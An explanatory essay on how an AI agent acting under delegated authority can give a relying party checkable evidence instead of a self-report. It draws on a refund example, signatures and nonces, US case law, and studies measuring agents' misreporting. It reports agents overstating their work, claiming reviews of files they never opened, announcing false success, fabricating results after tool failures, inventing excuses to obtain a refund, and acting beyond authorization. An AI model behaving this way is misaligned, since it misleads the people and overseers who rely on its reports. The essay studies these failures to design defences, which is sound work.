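# Acting under delegated authority: how an AI agent can show that its conditions are met

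## What is delegated authority, and what would count as showing its conditions are met?

Delegated authority is a right to act that one party gives another. For example, a board may let its treasurer pay invoices below a certain sum, or a patient may let a neighbour collect a prescription. The principal is the party whose authority is used, and the delegate is the party that uses it. Delegated authority nearly always has conditions about purpose, amount or time, and a delegate who breaks them acts without authority, even if the job turns out well.

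Increasingly, the delegate is an AI agent, a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as sending an email or moving money. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a working draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu distinguish what such a system is able to do from what it has a right to do. Among people, rules and professional norms maintain this distinction. An automated system will act up to the limit of its abilities unless somebody builds in access controls and checks. Bucci and Lu also hold that no automated system generates its own authority, so an agent may do something only because a person or organisation that held the right passed it on.

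The relying party is whoever else must then decide whether to accept what the delegate does, such as a bank, a server or another agent. It usually did not see the principal give permission, and it has to find out from the outside whether the preconditions hold, meaning the facts that must be true before the delegate may act.

### A refund on order 81

Alice is a manager at an online shop. At 14:00 she approves refunds on order 81 of up to $200 for one hour, and the approval is good for a single payment. At 14:40 an AI agent that handles the shop's complaints asks a payments service to refund $120 on that order, adding a note that Alice has approved. Alice is the principal, the agent is the delegate and the payments service is the relying party. The request is one line long, but it is only in order if all of the following hold:

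- Alice gave the approval.
- She had the power to give it.
- The order and the amount match what she approved.
- The hour has not passed.
- Nobody has used the approval already.

Alice's power is the easiest of these to overlook. If she runs the warehouse and has no say over refunds, her approval doesn't authorise a refund, even if it is genuine. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of an office shop run by an AI agent, describes a similar case. Staff were voting on a name for the agent's new manager, itself an AI. One employee told the agent that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and the agent accepted this without evidence. The employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague, and the agent announced that Mihir was now the chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to reverse the appointment. Even a full and honest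 count of the votes would not have made it valid, because a vote on a name gives nobody the power to appoint an executive.

An approval can also be partly used. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may place orders of up to $2,000 each, but no more than $50,000 in a week. Each order can be within the $2,000 limit while the total exceeds the weekly one, so the relying party needs a running total as well as the current order.

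### Could the delegate have produced the same thing anyway?

The note saying that Alice approved is a self-report, which is the delegate's own statement that something happened or that a precondition holds. Evidence is something the relying party can check without depending only on the delegate's word. Anything the delegate could have produced even if the condition were false is a self-report, regardless of its form.

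An agent can fabricate evidence that looks like proof of approval. Without Alice's involvement, it could make a screenshot of a message from her, write "approval received 14:02" in its own log, or sign the statement "Alice approved this" with its own key. But it could not forge Alice's own signature on an approval, so long as it has no access to her signing key.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a formal version of the same idea. Suppose a claim holds in one possible history and fails in another, but the checker would read identical records in both. Any rule for judging the claim must rely on those records, so it returns the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim fails, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it holds, so a rule that never errs must answer "undecidable".

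Zhao gives an invented teaching example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Whether the records support that claim depends on who wrote them. For one email, the agent's log refers to a grant, which is a signed record of what a principal allows, within what limits and until when. The separate server that issues grants recorded that the user approved this one for the same recipient and attachment, and a third system, the mail gateway, logged a matching delivery. For another email, the agent's log has only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, and the server's complete log contains no grant for it. That email contradicts the firm's claim, even though the user may well have meant to send it.

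The proof covers only rules that must never be wrong. A shop that can tolerate a few bad refunds might reasonably pay them based on the reports of an agent that is nearly always right, so it is worth measuring how accurate agents' reports are. But telling the truth sometimes prevents an agent from completing its task. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a simulated test by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which six agents each tried to recover a train fare after the deadline for claims. The passenger's bank wanted identity checks that she was not available to complete. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash made up reasons for her absence, saying first that she was overseas and later that she was somewhere remote with unreliable phone reception. The bank would have received much the same messages if she really had been abroad. Vals AI ran each model once, so the result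 doesn't show how often this happens, but a self-report fails the test if this can happen at all.

For each precondition, a relying party has to ask whether the agent could have produced the same evidence if that precondition were not met. Alice's signed approval is evidence that she approved, because the agent could not have produced it if she had never approved anything. It is no evidence that the approval is still valid, because the agent could easily produce the same document at 15:30, or a second time after collecting the first $120.

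### Hashes, signatures and nonces

Most evidence that an agent could not have made by itself comes from a few standard cryptographic tools. The definitions here follow the *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute.

A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, or an input that produces a hash chosen beforehand. If the payments service holds the hash of Alice's approval and someone changes "$200" to "$2,000", the altered text will have a different hash.

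A digital signature uses two related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. Alice signs "refunds on order 81, up to $200, until 15:00", and the payments service uses her public key to confirm that the holder of her private key signed exactly those words. Here her signed approval is the grant. At Zhao's firm, the user approves a grant, but a server issues and signs it.

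Signatures do not protect against replay, in which someone captures a valid message and presents it again. The approval also needs a nonce, a value that never repeats under the same key. Alice's approval carries the number 5531, and the payments service records 5531 as used when it pays, so a second request with the same approval fails.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a gateway, run by the relying party, that accepts a request only if the cryptographic proof is valid, the nonce is not on its list of used nonces, and the time falls inside the permitted window. The nonce and time checks establish freshness, meaning that the evidence describes the current situation. They work only if the proof covers both the nonce and the time. If it didn't cover the nonce, an agent could attach a new one to an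 old proof and be paid again. The protection also depends on record-keeping, because a service that loses its list of used nonces can pay twice on the same valid proof.

Brömme (2026) warns in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that a hash does not make a text true and that a signature does not show authorization. The payments service also cannot check everything. It takes as given Alice's public key, which it may have received from the shop when the shop opened its account. A trust root is a key, device or person that a check ultimately relies on but does not itself check.

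For the refund, the line between self-report and evidence falls as follows:

| Precondition | What the agent could produce even if it were false | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gave the approval | A note or log entry with her name in it | An approval with her signature, if the agent has no access to her key |
| She had the power to give it | A message describing her as the refunds manager | The shop's own record of who may approve what |
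| The order and amount match | A summary of what she approved | The signed text, which the service compares with the request |
| The hour has not passed | A timestamp that the agent wrote | The expiry time in the signed text, against the service's own clock |
| Nobody has used the approval | A statement that this is the first request | The service's list of used nonces |

Alice's signature alone is enough only for the top row. The shop has to confirm that she has the power to approve. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that checks authority against the organisation's own versioned record, which also governs its human delegates, and checks that the entry is still current each time someone relies on it. To account for Madhira's weekly total, the protocol reserves the amount against both the single and cumulative limits before it issues a single-use credential.

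### Five claims that evidence can support

The preconditions concern whether the refund may go ahead, but people also want to know other things about an agent. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish five kinds of evidence: who the agent is, what a principal delegated to it, whether this particular request meets the policy, what the system executed, and what somebody can trace afterwards. The refund example has gaps in all five. Their formal work concentrates on the middle of the list and turns authorization into a relation that a program can check.

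**Identity and delegation.** Even if the payments service is certain that the request comes from the shop's complaints agent, Alice may never have heard of order 81. Knowing who is responsible for the agent would not help much either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which expires and might, for example, let the agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times.

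US banks faced a less clear-cut version of this gap in October 2026. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that customers had given their usernames and passwords to AI agents that the banks had never vetted. Most of these agents were following their users' instructions, but some appeared to do things nobody had authorized, such as calling a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. A correct password doesn't show whether the customer authorized what the agent is doing. According to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), a senior bank official said that banks have trouble telling one agent from another, and telling an agent that a customer authorized from one that has gone rogue. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that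 the bank be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions it needs for the action, none of which a shared password can show.

**Delegation and policy.** Even with Alice's signed approval, the agent can still ask for $120 on order 18, $250 on order 81, or the right refund at 15:20. The shop may also have rules that her approval doesn't mention. Madhira describes an IT agent that orders from an outside vendor without involving procurement. The agent's identity is not in doubt, but the order still bypasses the company's financial controls. Bucci and Lu likewise hold that a valid delegation does not confirm that an action is appropriate under current conditions. They want the relying party to refuse when it cannot complete the check.

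**Policy and execution.** Suppose the payments service completes the check at 14:40 and finds that a refund of $120 on order 81 meets every rule. The check approves only the request, so a software fault could still send $1,200, or send $120 to the wrong card. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández regard this gap between approval and execution as structural, because a proof made before the action cannot constrain what the software does next. Closing the gap requires evidence from the moment of execution, such as a verifiable receipt. Their prototype has no such mechanism, and they list the problem as open.

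**Execution and traceability.** A receipt showing that $120 reached the right card at 14:41 is good evidence of what happened to the money, but not of whether Alice's terms allowed the refund. The receipt would look the same if the agent had acted without approval. If an auditor asks six months later who let the refund through, tracing it back to Alice requires records kept that day: the signed approval, the result of the check, the version of the refund policy then in force, and something that links them to this payment. Bucci and Lu therefore want logs to record the authority behind an action along with the action itself.

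## Why do courts and auditors not take a delegate's word?

The payments service in the refund example has the same problem as anyone who deals with officials, police officers or company staff. These people all act on somebody else's authority, and any of them can say that the conditions were met. American courts have spent about two centuries working out when such a statement is enough, and they gave one of their fullest answers in a dispute over oil.

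### The ban on hot oil

In the early 1930s Texas and other states limited how much oil each producer could pump, and the industry called anything above the limit "hot oil". A federal law of June 1933 authorized the president to ban shipments of hot oil between states or abroad. Violators could face a fine of up to $1,000, up to six months in prison, or both. Franklin Roosevelt imposed the ban on 11 July in a single sentence that cited the law but gave no facts or reasons. The interior secretary then told producers to swear every month that none of their oil was over the limit, and to keep their books open to inspectors. The government demanded much more evidence from the producers than it had offered for the ban.

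The Panama Refining Company, which owned a Texas refinery, sued to stop the enforcement. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in its favour on two grounds. The better-known ground is that Congress, the principal, had in effect given the president the power to make law, which the Constitution does not allow, because it had set no policy or standard for the ban and had required no finding of fact.

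The other ground concerns what the delegate must show. The 1933 law opened with a list of general aims, such as ending unfair competition and conserving natural resources. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes assumed, for the sake of argument, that these aims set conditions on the president's power. Even then, he wrote, the president would have to meet the conditions and "to show that compliance as the ground of his prohibition". If the president could pick any aim from the list and act on it without finding any facts, he would be under no real conditions. Hughes wrote that before the state punishes someone for breaking an official's order, it must appear that the official had authority to give the order, and if that authority depends on determinations of fact, "those determinations must be shown".

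The Court also considered the argument that it should assume the president was acting for the public good. Hughes replied that the issue was authority, and that even the best motives cannot replace it. The same applies to an AI agent. The shop may be sure that its complaints agent would never try to cheat anyone, but the payments service can't tell from that whether Alice approved the refund.

Justice Benjamin Cardozo dissented. He thought the law's aims gave the president a clear enough standard, and he noted that the record was full of evidence of the damage hot oil did to law-abiding dealers and to the oil fields. Hughes did not dispute this evidence, but on his second ground, the ban would have failed even if every fact needed to justify it had been true.

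Part of the litigation also concerned a rule that no longer existed. One group of oil companies challenged a paragraph of the petroleum industry's code that limited production. An executive order had deleted that paragraph in September 1933, a month before they sued, but the companies, the prosecutors and the lower courts did not know this. People bound by a rule can't tell what there is to dispute if they can't see its current text.

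### What a delegate has to show

Hughes was asking for a finding, which is only a self-report. If Roosevelt had added "I find that hot oil is causing unfair competition", he would have committed himself to a definite claim that somebody could prove wrong. That would have had some value, but it would not have been evidence that the claim was true. Two railway cases show what else the Court expected.

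In *United States v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad* (1935), Justice Louis Brandeis considered an order about reverse gear, the mechanism that sets a steam locomotive's direction of travel. Drivers moved the gear by hand on about half of American locomotives and mostly with compressed air on the rest. Two unions complained that hand-operated gear was dangerous. An examiner for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, heard 337 witnesses over 55 days, whose testimony filled 6,491 pages. The commission then ordered the railways to fit power gear to all new steam locomotives and to the heavier existing ones.

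The Court held the order void. The commission could require a device only where it was needed to remove "unnecessary peril to life or limb". In its report, the commission correctly asked whether hand gear caused unnecessary peril compared with power gear. It concluded that safety required the change but never answered that question. Brandeis wrote that the commission had left the answer "entirely to inference", and he did not consider whether the testimony would have supported a finding of unnecessary peril.

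The commission had to find explicitly that hand gear was unnecessarily dangerous, even though its finding that safety requires power gear came very close. Every locomotive is somewhat dangerous, and Congress had let the commission order improvements only to remove unnecessary danger. An AI agent can easily make the same mistake of supporting a similar claim instead of the one required. It might send the payments service photographs of a broken vase, a letter from the customer and an argument that she deserves her money back. All of it could be true without showing that Alice approved a refund on order 81.

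Brandeis required the commission to state only the findings on which its power depended. A full statement of its reasons would have helped the courts, but omitting it would not have made the order void.

In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1913), the Court had considered whether a finding needs evidence to support it. The New Orleans Board of Trade had complained about freight rates to nearby cities, and the commission had found the rates unreasonable. The government argued that the commission's finding was final even if no substantial evidence supported it, and that courts should presume the commission had relied on information from its own enquiries, including information that nobody had presented at the hearing.

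Justice Joseph Lamar rejected both arguments. "A finding without evidence is arbitrary and baseless," he wrote. If hidden information could support a finding, no one could show that an order lacked support, because the government could always reply that the commission knew something more. The railway had to be able to see the evidence, question the witnesses and answer with evidence of its own.

The commission still won the case. The railway had raised one typical rate, from New Orleans to Mobile, from 25 to 38 cents per 100 pounds. It had originally kept the rate low to compete with boats, but it admitted that this competition had ended. The low rate seems to have continued for some years afterwards, which suggested that it was profitable. The railway also had evidence, but the Court declined to weigh it against the commission's. The commission needed only substantial evidence on the record,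 where the railway could challenge it.

Courts do not always insist on seeing the underlying data. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a dispute over disability benefits, an expert estimated how many jobs the claimant could still do but would not hand over the private surveys behind her estimate. The Supreme Court held that her testimony could still count as substantial evidence. According to Go Syfert, a dissent relied on the 1913 decision. The claimant's lawyer had been able to question the expert, but the payments service cannot usefully question a one-line note from an agent.

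### Agency law, search warrants and audits

Similar rules exist outside regulation. In agency law, which governs people who act for others, the doctrine of apparent authority can bind a principal to a deal it never authorized. H2O's *Apparent Authority* (2024), a note in an open casebook, quotes the rule from section 2.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law. The other party must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and that belief must be "traceable to the principal's manifestations", so an agent's own actions cannot create apparent authority.

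If the shop had told the payments service that its complaints agent may make refunds of up to $200, the service could rely on that statement even if Alice had privately told the agent to stop. But if only the agent has mentioned a $200 limit, the service has nothing from the shop to rely on. AI developers have begun to give their models similar rules about approvals relayed by someone else.

A police officer who wants a search warrant must persuade a magistrate that there is probable cause. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police had received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of dealing in drugs. It predicted that the wife would drive to Florida and that the husband would fly down and drive the car back. Investigators watched the husband make the trip, and the Supreme Court upheld the warrant. The decision relaxed the rules on tips from informants but still required that a magistrate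 have enough facts to reach an independent judgment. An officer's sworn statement that he has good reason to believe a crime has occurred is not enough. The letter alone would not have been enough either, but the police had confirmed part of it themselves.

Auditors have a comparable rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, which applies to audits of companies listed in the US, lets auditors question a company's staff. But under the standard, the answers alone are not enough to support a conclusion that a financial control works, or to reduce the risk of a mistaken audit to an acceptable level. If the finance director says that a manager approves every payment, the auditor has to check some payments for the approvals. The director may be honestly describing the procedure as she designed it, without knowing that her staff stopped following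 it in March.

### The argument the rules share

These rules differ in how much they demand. Apparent authority depends on where a belief came from, a warrant on how likely a crime is, and an audit on how much risk remains. Still, much the same argument supports all of them:

1. The delegate's power is what is in doubt, so the delegate's word cannot establish it.
2. The principal usually cannot see what the delegate saw or why it acted.
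3. Someone affected by the action cannot contest grounds that nobody has shown.
4. So the delegate should have to produce something that others can check.

Taking a delegate's word can be circular. An official's statement may have special legal force because of the office, but if the office gives power only when some condition holds, the official cannot use that force to establish the condition. This argument is strong but narrow, because it leaves the official in the same position as any other witness, and people reasonably believe witnesses all the time. An agent that is nearly always right may be worth believing too, but only because of its record, and saying that it acts for the shop adds nothing to its credibility.

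Alice was not there when the agent decided to ask for $120, so she doesn't know its reasons, which messages it read, or whether one of them tricked it. People have the same problem with human staff, but they know a good deal about how other people think and what they are afraid of losing.

Anthropic makes a broader version of this point about its own model, Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, it describes the character and behaviour it wants the model to have, and it uses the document in training. It asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, because people "can't yet verify" whether an AI's values and abilities are good enough for them to trust its judgment. They therefore can't distinguish a model that deserves more freedom from one that doesn't. The argument doesn't assume that Claude is wrong, and Anthropic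 accepts that it may restrict a trustworthy model in ways it would regret if it could verify that the model was trustworthy. Anthropic says trust normally depends on insight into someone's intentions and abilities, through direct checks, a track record or both, and it plans to give Claude more freedom as the means of checking improve.

The constitution is mostly about a model's values, which are much harder to check than a refund. But it also notes that Claude often has limited context, cannot always verify what it reads, and may be the target of deliberate deception. If Claude finds what looks like fraud, it may not know of an innocent explanation or of an investigation already under way. So the agent may have evidence that its principal lacks, while the principal knows things that would change what the evidence means. Unlike a bare assurance, evidence that both can see helps with both problems.

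The railway in the 1913 case could not have contested evidence it never saw, even if the commission were always right. When an agent is more accurate, there is less reason to check its reports on the principal's behalf. But that accuracy helps a customer much less if the agent has frozen her account, because she still has no way to point out a fact it got wrong.

None of this leads to a demand for evidence of everything, since every check has to stop at something that people simply trust.

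### When courts do take an official's word

The main precedent on the other side is *Martin v. Mott* (1827). A 1795 law let the president call out the militia if the country was invaded or in imminent danger of invasion. During the War of 1812, Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, refused to report for duty. A court martial fined him, and when a deputy marshal took his goods to pay the fine, Mott sued. He objected, among other things, that nobody had claimed in court that the danger really existed.

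Justice Joseph Story ruled against him. Story held that when a law gives someone the power to act on his own opinion of the facts, that person is the sole judge of whether the facts exist. He reasoned that an army cannot wait while each soldier demands proof of an invasion, and that the best evidence might be secret or fall short of what a court would accept. He added that courts should presume a public officer obeys the law until someone shows otherwise, and that voters and Congress can deal with a president who abuses the power.

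Neither of the 1935 decisions overruled *Martin v. Mott*. Hughes cited it in a footnote, among cases about executive actions that courts do not review, and Brandeis also noted that a different rule applied to such actions. The "must be shown" rule therefore never covered everything a president does.

Story's reasoning also fits the general argument better than it first appears to. In his reading, Congress had made the president's opinion the condition for using the power it granted. Alice could do the same by signing an approval for "any refund up to $200 that the agent considers fair". The payments service would then have no reason to check whether a refund was fair. Mott could read the law of 1795 himself, but the service would still need evidence that Alice had given the agent that much discretion, since it can't otherwise know what she intended.

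The modern law lets the president take control of a state's National Guard in certain situations, including when he is unable to execute federal law with "the regular forces". When the Trump administration sent Guard troops into several cities in 2025, it relied on *Martin v. Mott* to argue that courts could not review the president's decision that this condition was met. In June the federal appeals court for the western states rejected that argument in a case about Los Angeles, but held that review must be highly deferential. It looked at the evidence of violence against federal officers and property, and let the president keep control of the troops for the time being. In October a trial judge in Oregon agreed that courts owe the president great deference, but found that his account of events in Portland was too far from the facts.

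In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let the administration deploy the Guard in Illinois while the litigation continued. Its order rested on the meaning of "regular forces", which the majority thought probably referred to the military, so it did not settle how far judges should defer to the president about facts. By then, the lower courts had given *Martin v. Mott* a smaller role than Story did, allowing the president a wide margin of judgment but looking for some facts to support it.

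Courts have also become more deferential to ordinary agencies. Goldstein (2026), in *The Lost World of Jurisdictional and Constitutional Facts*, traces the history of "jurisdictional facts", the facts on which an agency's power over a dispute depends. Courts once decided these for themselves, and in *Crowell v. Benson* (1932) the Supreme Court even required a new hearing for some of them. A leading casebook devoted 51 pages to this doctrine and a related one about constitutional rights in 1940, but by 2011 it mentioned neither. Judges now generally accept an agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate.

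Goldstein describes good reasons for the decline. Nobody found a principled way to separate jurisdictional facts from other facts, so a losing party could ask a court to retry almost any issue, and the agency's own hearing might be pointless. Agencies may also know their subject better than judges do. Exceptions remain where the stakes are very high. For example, when the government wants to deport someone, courts often decide for themselves whether that person is a US citizen.

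This history is a weaker objection to the "must be shown" rule than it might seem, because the old doctrine was about who makes the final decision on a fact. That doctrine could disappear while agencies still had to put their evidence on the record. Goldstein concludes that Americans gave up strict review of agencies' findings in exchange for strict procedures for making them. For an AI agent to receive the same deference, it would need equivalent procedures. Its principal would have to know how it gathers facts, and other people would need a chance to see and answer those facts.

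### Is an action legitimate if its condition was met but never shown?

Suppose Alice did approve the refund, but the agent lost her signed approval and sent only its own note, and the payments service paid anyway. Everyone got what they were supposed to get, so it is not obvious that anything went wrong.

Under ordinary agency law, the refund was authorized. H2O explains that actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal said or did. Alice's approval therefore gave the agent authority at 14:00, even if no one else saw it. Under the rule in *Baltimore & Ohio*, by contrast, an order without the necessary finding was void even if hand gear was in fact unnecessarily dangerous.

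The two rules deal with different relationships. Alice and her agent both agreed to the arrangement, and the main question between them and the payments service is who bears the loss if something goes wrong. The railways had not agreed to anything. The commission was imposing a cost on them, and its power to do so was limited for their protection. If the commission did not have to show that it had stayed within that limit, the railways would have had to trust that it had.

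Whether an action can be legitimate without proof that its conditions were met therefore depends on whom it affects. If an agent spends its own principal's money with the principal's real consent, the action can still be legitimate, though the missing proof is a fault in the process. But showing the grounds is part of what makes an action legitimate when an agent cuts off somebody's benefits or closes an account.

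The payments service was at fault even in the harmless case, because it would have paid on a false note too.

### Do rules for people apply to software?

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, find agency law useful as a list of what can go wrong, including unclear authority, rogue actions and third parties who don't know what the agent may do. But they argue that applying it directly is the wrong way to manage AI agents, which some legal scholars want society to treat as agents in the full legal sense. Human agents respond to incentives and penalties, but AI agents are software, so Desai and Riedl would rather rely partly on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed channels through which one program makes requests of another. They also want developers to train AI agents with the duty of loyalty in mind, which they say current computer science lacks.

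This objection mostly concerns remedies. A payments service that refuses any request without a valid signed approval uses an API roughly as Desai and Riedl recommend, and it also applies the rule that an agent cannot vouch for its own authority. The circularity argument applies whether or not the agent is a person, and so does the customer's interest in seeing the grounds for a decision against her.

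The comparison between AI agents and human delegates is weakest on penalties. An officer who lies to get a warrant can be prosecuted, and a finance director who misleads the auditors may lose her career, so there is some reason to believe them even without evidence. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* criticizes Anthropic's comparison between Claude and an experienced professional on this point. It argues that society gives professionals discretion partly because they are licensed and can be sued or fired, and that Claude does not face those consequences. If that is right, an AI agent's word deserves less weight than that of an equally accurate person, because the agent faces no penalty for being wrong.

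Software also weakens some of the arguments for deference. Story worried about soldiers who would stop to demand proof while an enemy was landing, and the reverse-gear hearings took 55 days, but a payments service can check a signature and an expiry time in a fraction of a second. Secrecy is still a concern, since the evidence for an action may contain a patient's records or a company's prices. There are also many preconditions that a program can't check, such as whether a customer has been treated fairly. For those, a relying party may have little evidence except the agent's account, so it matters a great deal how often such accounts are accurate.

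## How reliable are AI agents' reports of their own work?

The program that runs an AI agent can record every call the agent makes to a software tool, so researchers can compare what the agent told its user with what it did. Most of this research concerns coding agents, which edit files and run commands for programmers and finish with a written report. That report is often the only account of the work that the programmer reads.

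In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). Each report made about six checkable claims, and the records supported most of them.

Few of the false claims were entirely made up. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated how much the work had achieved. Two agents, for example, had good evidence for something close to what they claimed. One sent off a fix and announced that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had been run on the previous version. The other passed 225 tests and reported "Done", although it had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project.

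### Files that nobody opened

Real sessions show how common misreporting is, but their tasks vary too much to compare models. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built a controlled test called OverclaimBench. It has five review tasks, such as auditing the code of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and each set of files contains one to four planted defects. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, leaving 1,140 runs. The researchers gave the agents working tools, did not tell them to cheat, and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review.

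Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. The agent said it had read everything in 409 and did not mention the gap in 213. It disclosed the gap in the other 152. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

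In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments program. That was true, but a reader would naturally assume it had also read them all, and it had opened only 136. In another run, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review.

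Agents that skipped files but claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted skipping files missed 77%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also used only five tasks. The count of unopened files came from the records, but an AI model judged whether each incomplete report was misleading. It nearly always reached the same verdict when it judged the same reports again, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

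### What a claim of completeness is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a statement. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the statement is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the statement is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence gives no support either way, because it is equally likely whether the statement is true or false. Multiplying the odds that the statement is true, as judged before seeing the evidence, by the ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

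Suppose someone receives a report from a random OverclaimBench run, and the agent says that it read every file. Before reading the report, the chance that the review was complete is 366 in 1,140, or 32%. As odds, that is 366 to 774, or about 0.47. Agents made the claim in 409 of the 774 incomplete runs, which is 52.8%. Smyth and colleagues did not count how many of the complete runs made it too, so take the most favourable case, in which all 366 did:

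- The likelihood ratio is 100% divided by 52.8%, or about 1.9.
- The new odds are 0.47 × 1.9, or about 0.9.
- The chance that the review was complete is therefore 366 out of 775, or 47%.

So even on the most favorable assumption, an agent that said it had read everything had only a 47% chance of having done so. If only 80% of the complete runs made the claim, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the chance to 42%. Whether 47% is good enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

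The ratio also varies by model. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, so the ratio for its claim could be about 10. But in 54 of the other 74, its report didn't mention the gap, and a reader who assumed that a report with no mention of a gap meant a full review would usually be wrong.

Alice's signature on a refund approval has a far higher ratio than any of these. If she never approved the refund, an agent without her key has almost no chance of producing her signature, so the denominator is close to zero. A quick way to estimate the denominator is to ask whether the agent could have produced the same evidence even if its claim were false.

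Admissions of failure seem to deserve more trust than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted failure or only partial completion. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because an agent has little to gain by inventing a failure.

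### Refunds that never reached the database

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", where an agent says it has finished a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it has refunded $686 to her card when the database has no such refund. The main data were 9,876 recorded conversations from a public benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program compares the final state of the system with the correct one.

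The agents failed 1,730 of the tasks. In 616 of these failures (36%), the closing message claimed success. Advani used word patterns to sort the messages and could not classify 361 of them. People who checked a sample by hand agreed with the sorting about nine times in ten.

The same calculation gives a much higher figure here. The agents completed 82% of the tasks, so if they always reported their successes, their claims of success were right up to 93% of the time (89% if all the unclassified messages were also claims of success). Yet the likelihood ratio is only about 2.8, not far above the 1.9 from OverclaimBench. The customer-service agents' claims were right more often mainly because the agents completed more of their tasks, and only slightly because they were more candid about failing. A shop that finds its agent's reports 93% accurate on easy requests should therefore expect much lower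 accuracy on harder ones.

False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks. In the telecoms tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. Agents may make fewer false claims when a second party can check them, which would be a strong argument for letting relying parties check the facts themselves. But the 3% comes from one domain and 15 cases, and Advani presents it as an observation, not as proof of a cause.

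The models are also dated. The customer-service conversations came from models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer versions have since replaced. Advani repeated the analysis on a second benchmark, where agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, and found that they recorded "success" in 76% of 1,879 failed runs. Those agents ran on much older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

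### Can another AI catch a false report?

Advani asked five AI models to read the customer-service conversations and pick out the false successes. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.64, and giving the models the full task specification did not help. A simple statistical program based on word frequencies scored about 0.83.

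The judges seem to have relied on tone. They rated agents that admitted failure as having done worse than agents that falsely claimed success. The judges were also old models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini.

Yang and colleagues got much better results in November 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. They gave it the agent's record and a list of common kinds of misreport, and had it check each claim separately. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, missing about one in eight, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, so checking one claim at a time against a record evidently helps. The improvement over Advani's results is not all due to better models, because Advani's judges had a different task, which was to decide whether a whole job had succeeded. Yang's method also requires a trustworthy record.

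### When a tool fails without saying so

Some misreporting may come from faulty tools. Suppose the complaints agent looks up Alice's approval, and the approvals system returns "status: ok" but with the approver's name blanked out. The lookup has failed but is marked as a success, so the agent has to notice the failure itself.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for facts it could get only from a tool, such as a bank balance, and made sure that the tool returned nothing usable. In 10 to 25% of cases, the model made up an answer, passed on the unusable value as if it were real, or gave a false reason for declining, depending on the instructions.

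Nearly all of this misreporting happened when the tool's reply did not show that the tool had failed. Under the researchers' standard instructions, the model misreported 45% of the time when the reply was marked "ok" but the value was blanked out, and never when the reply was marked as an error. Under the other instructions compared, it misreported at most 1.2% of the time when the reply was marked as an error.

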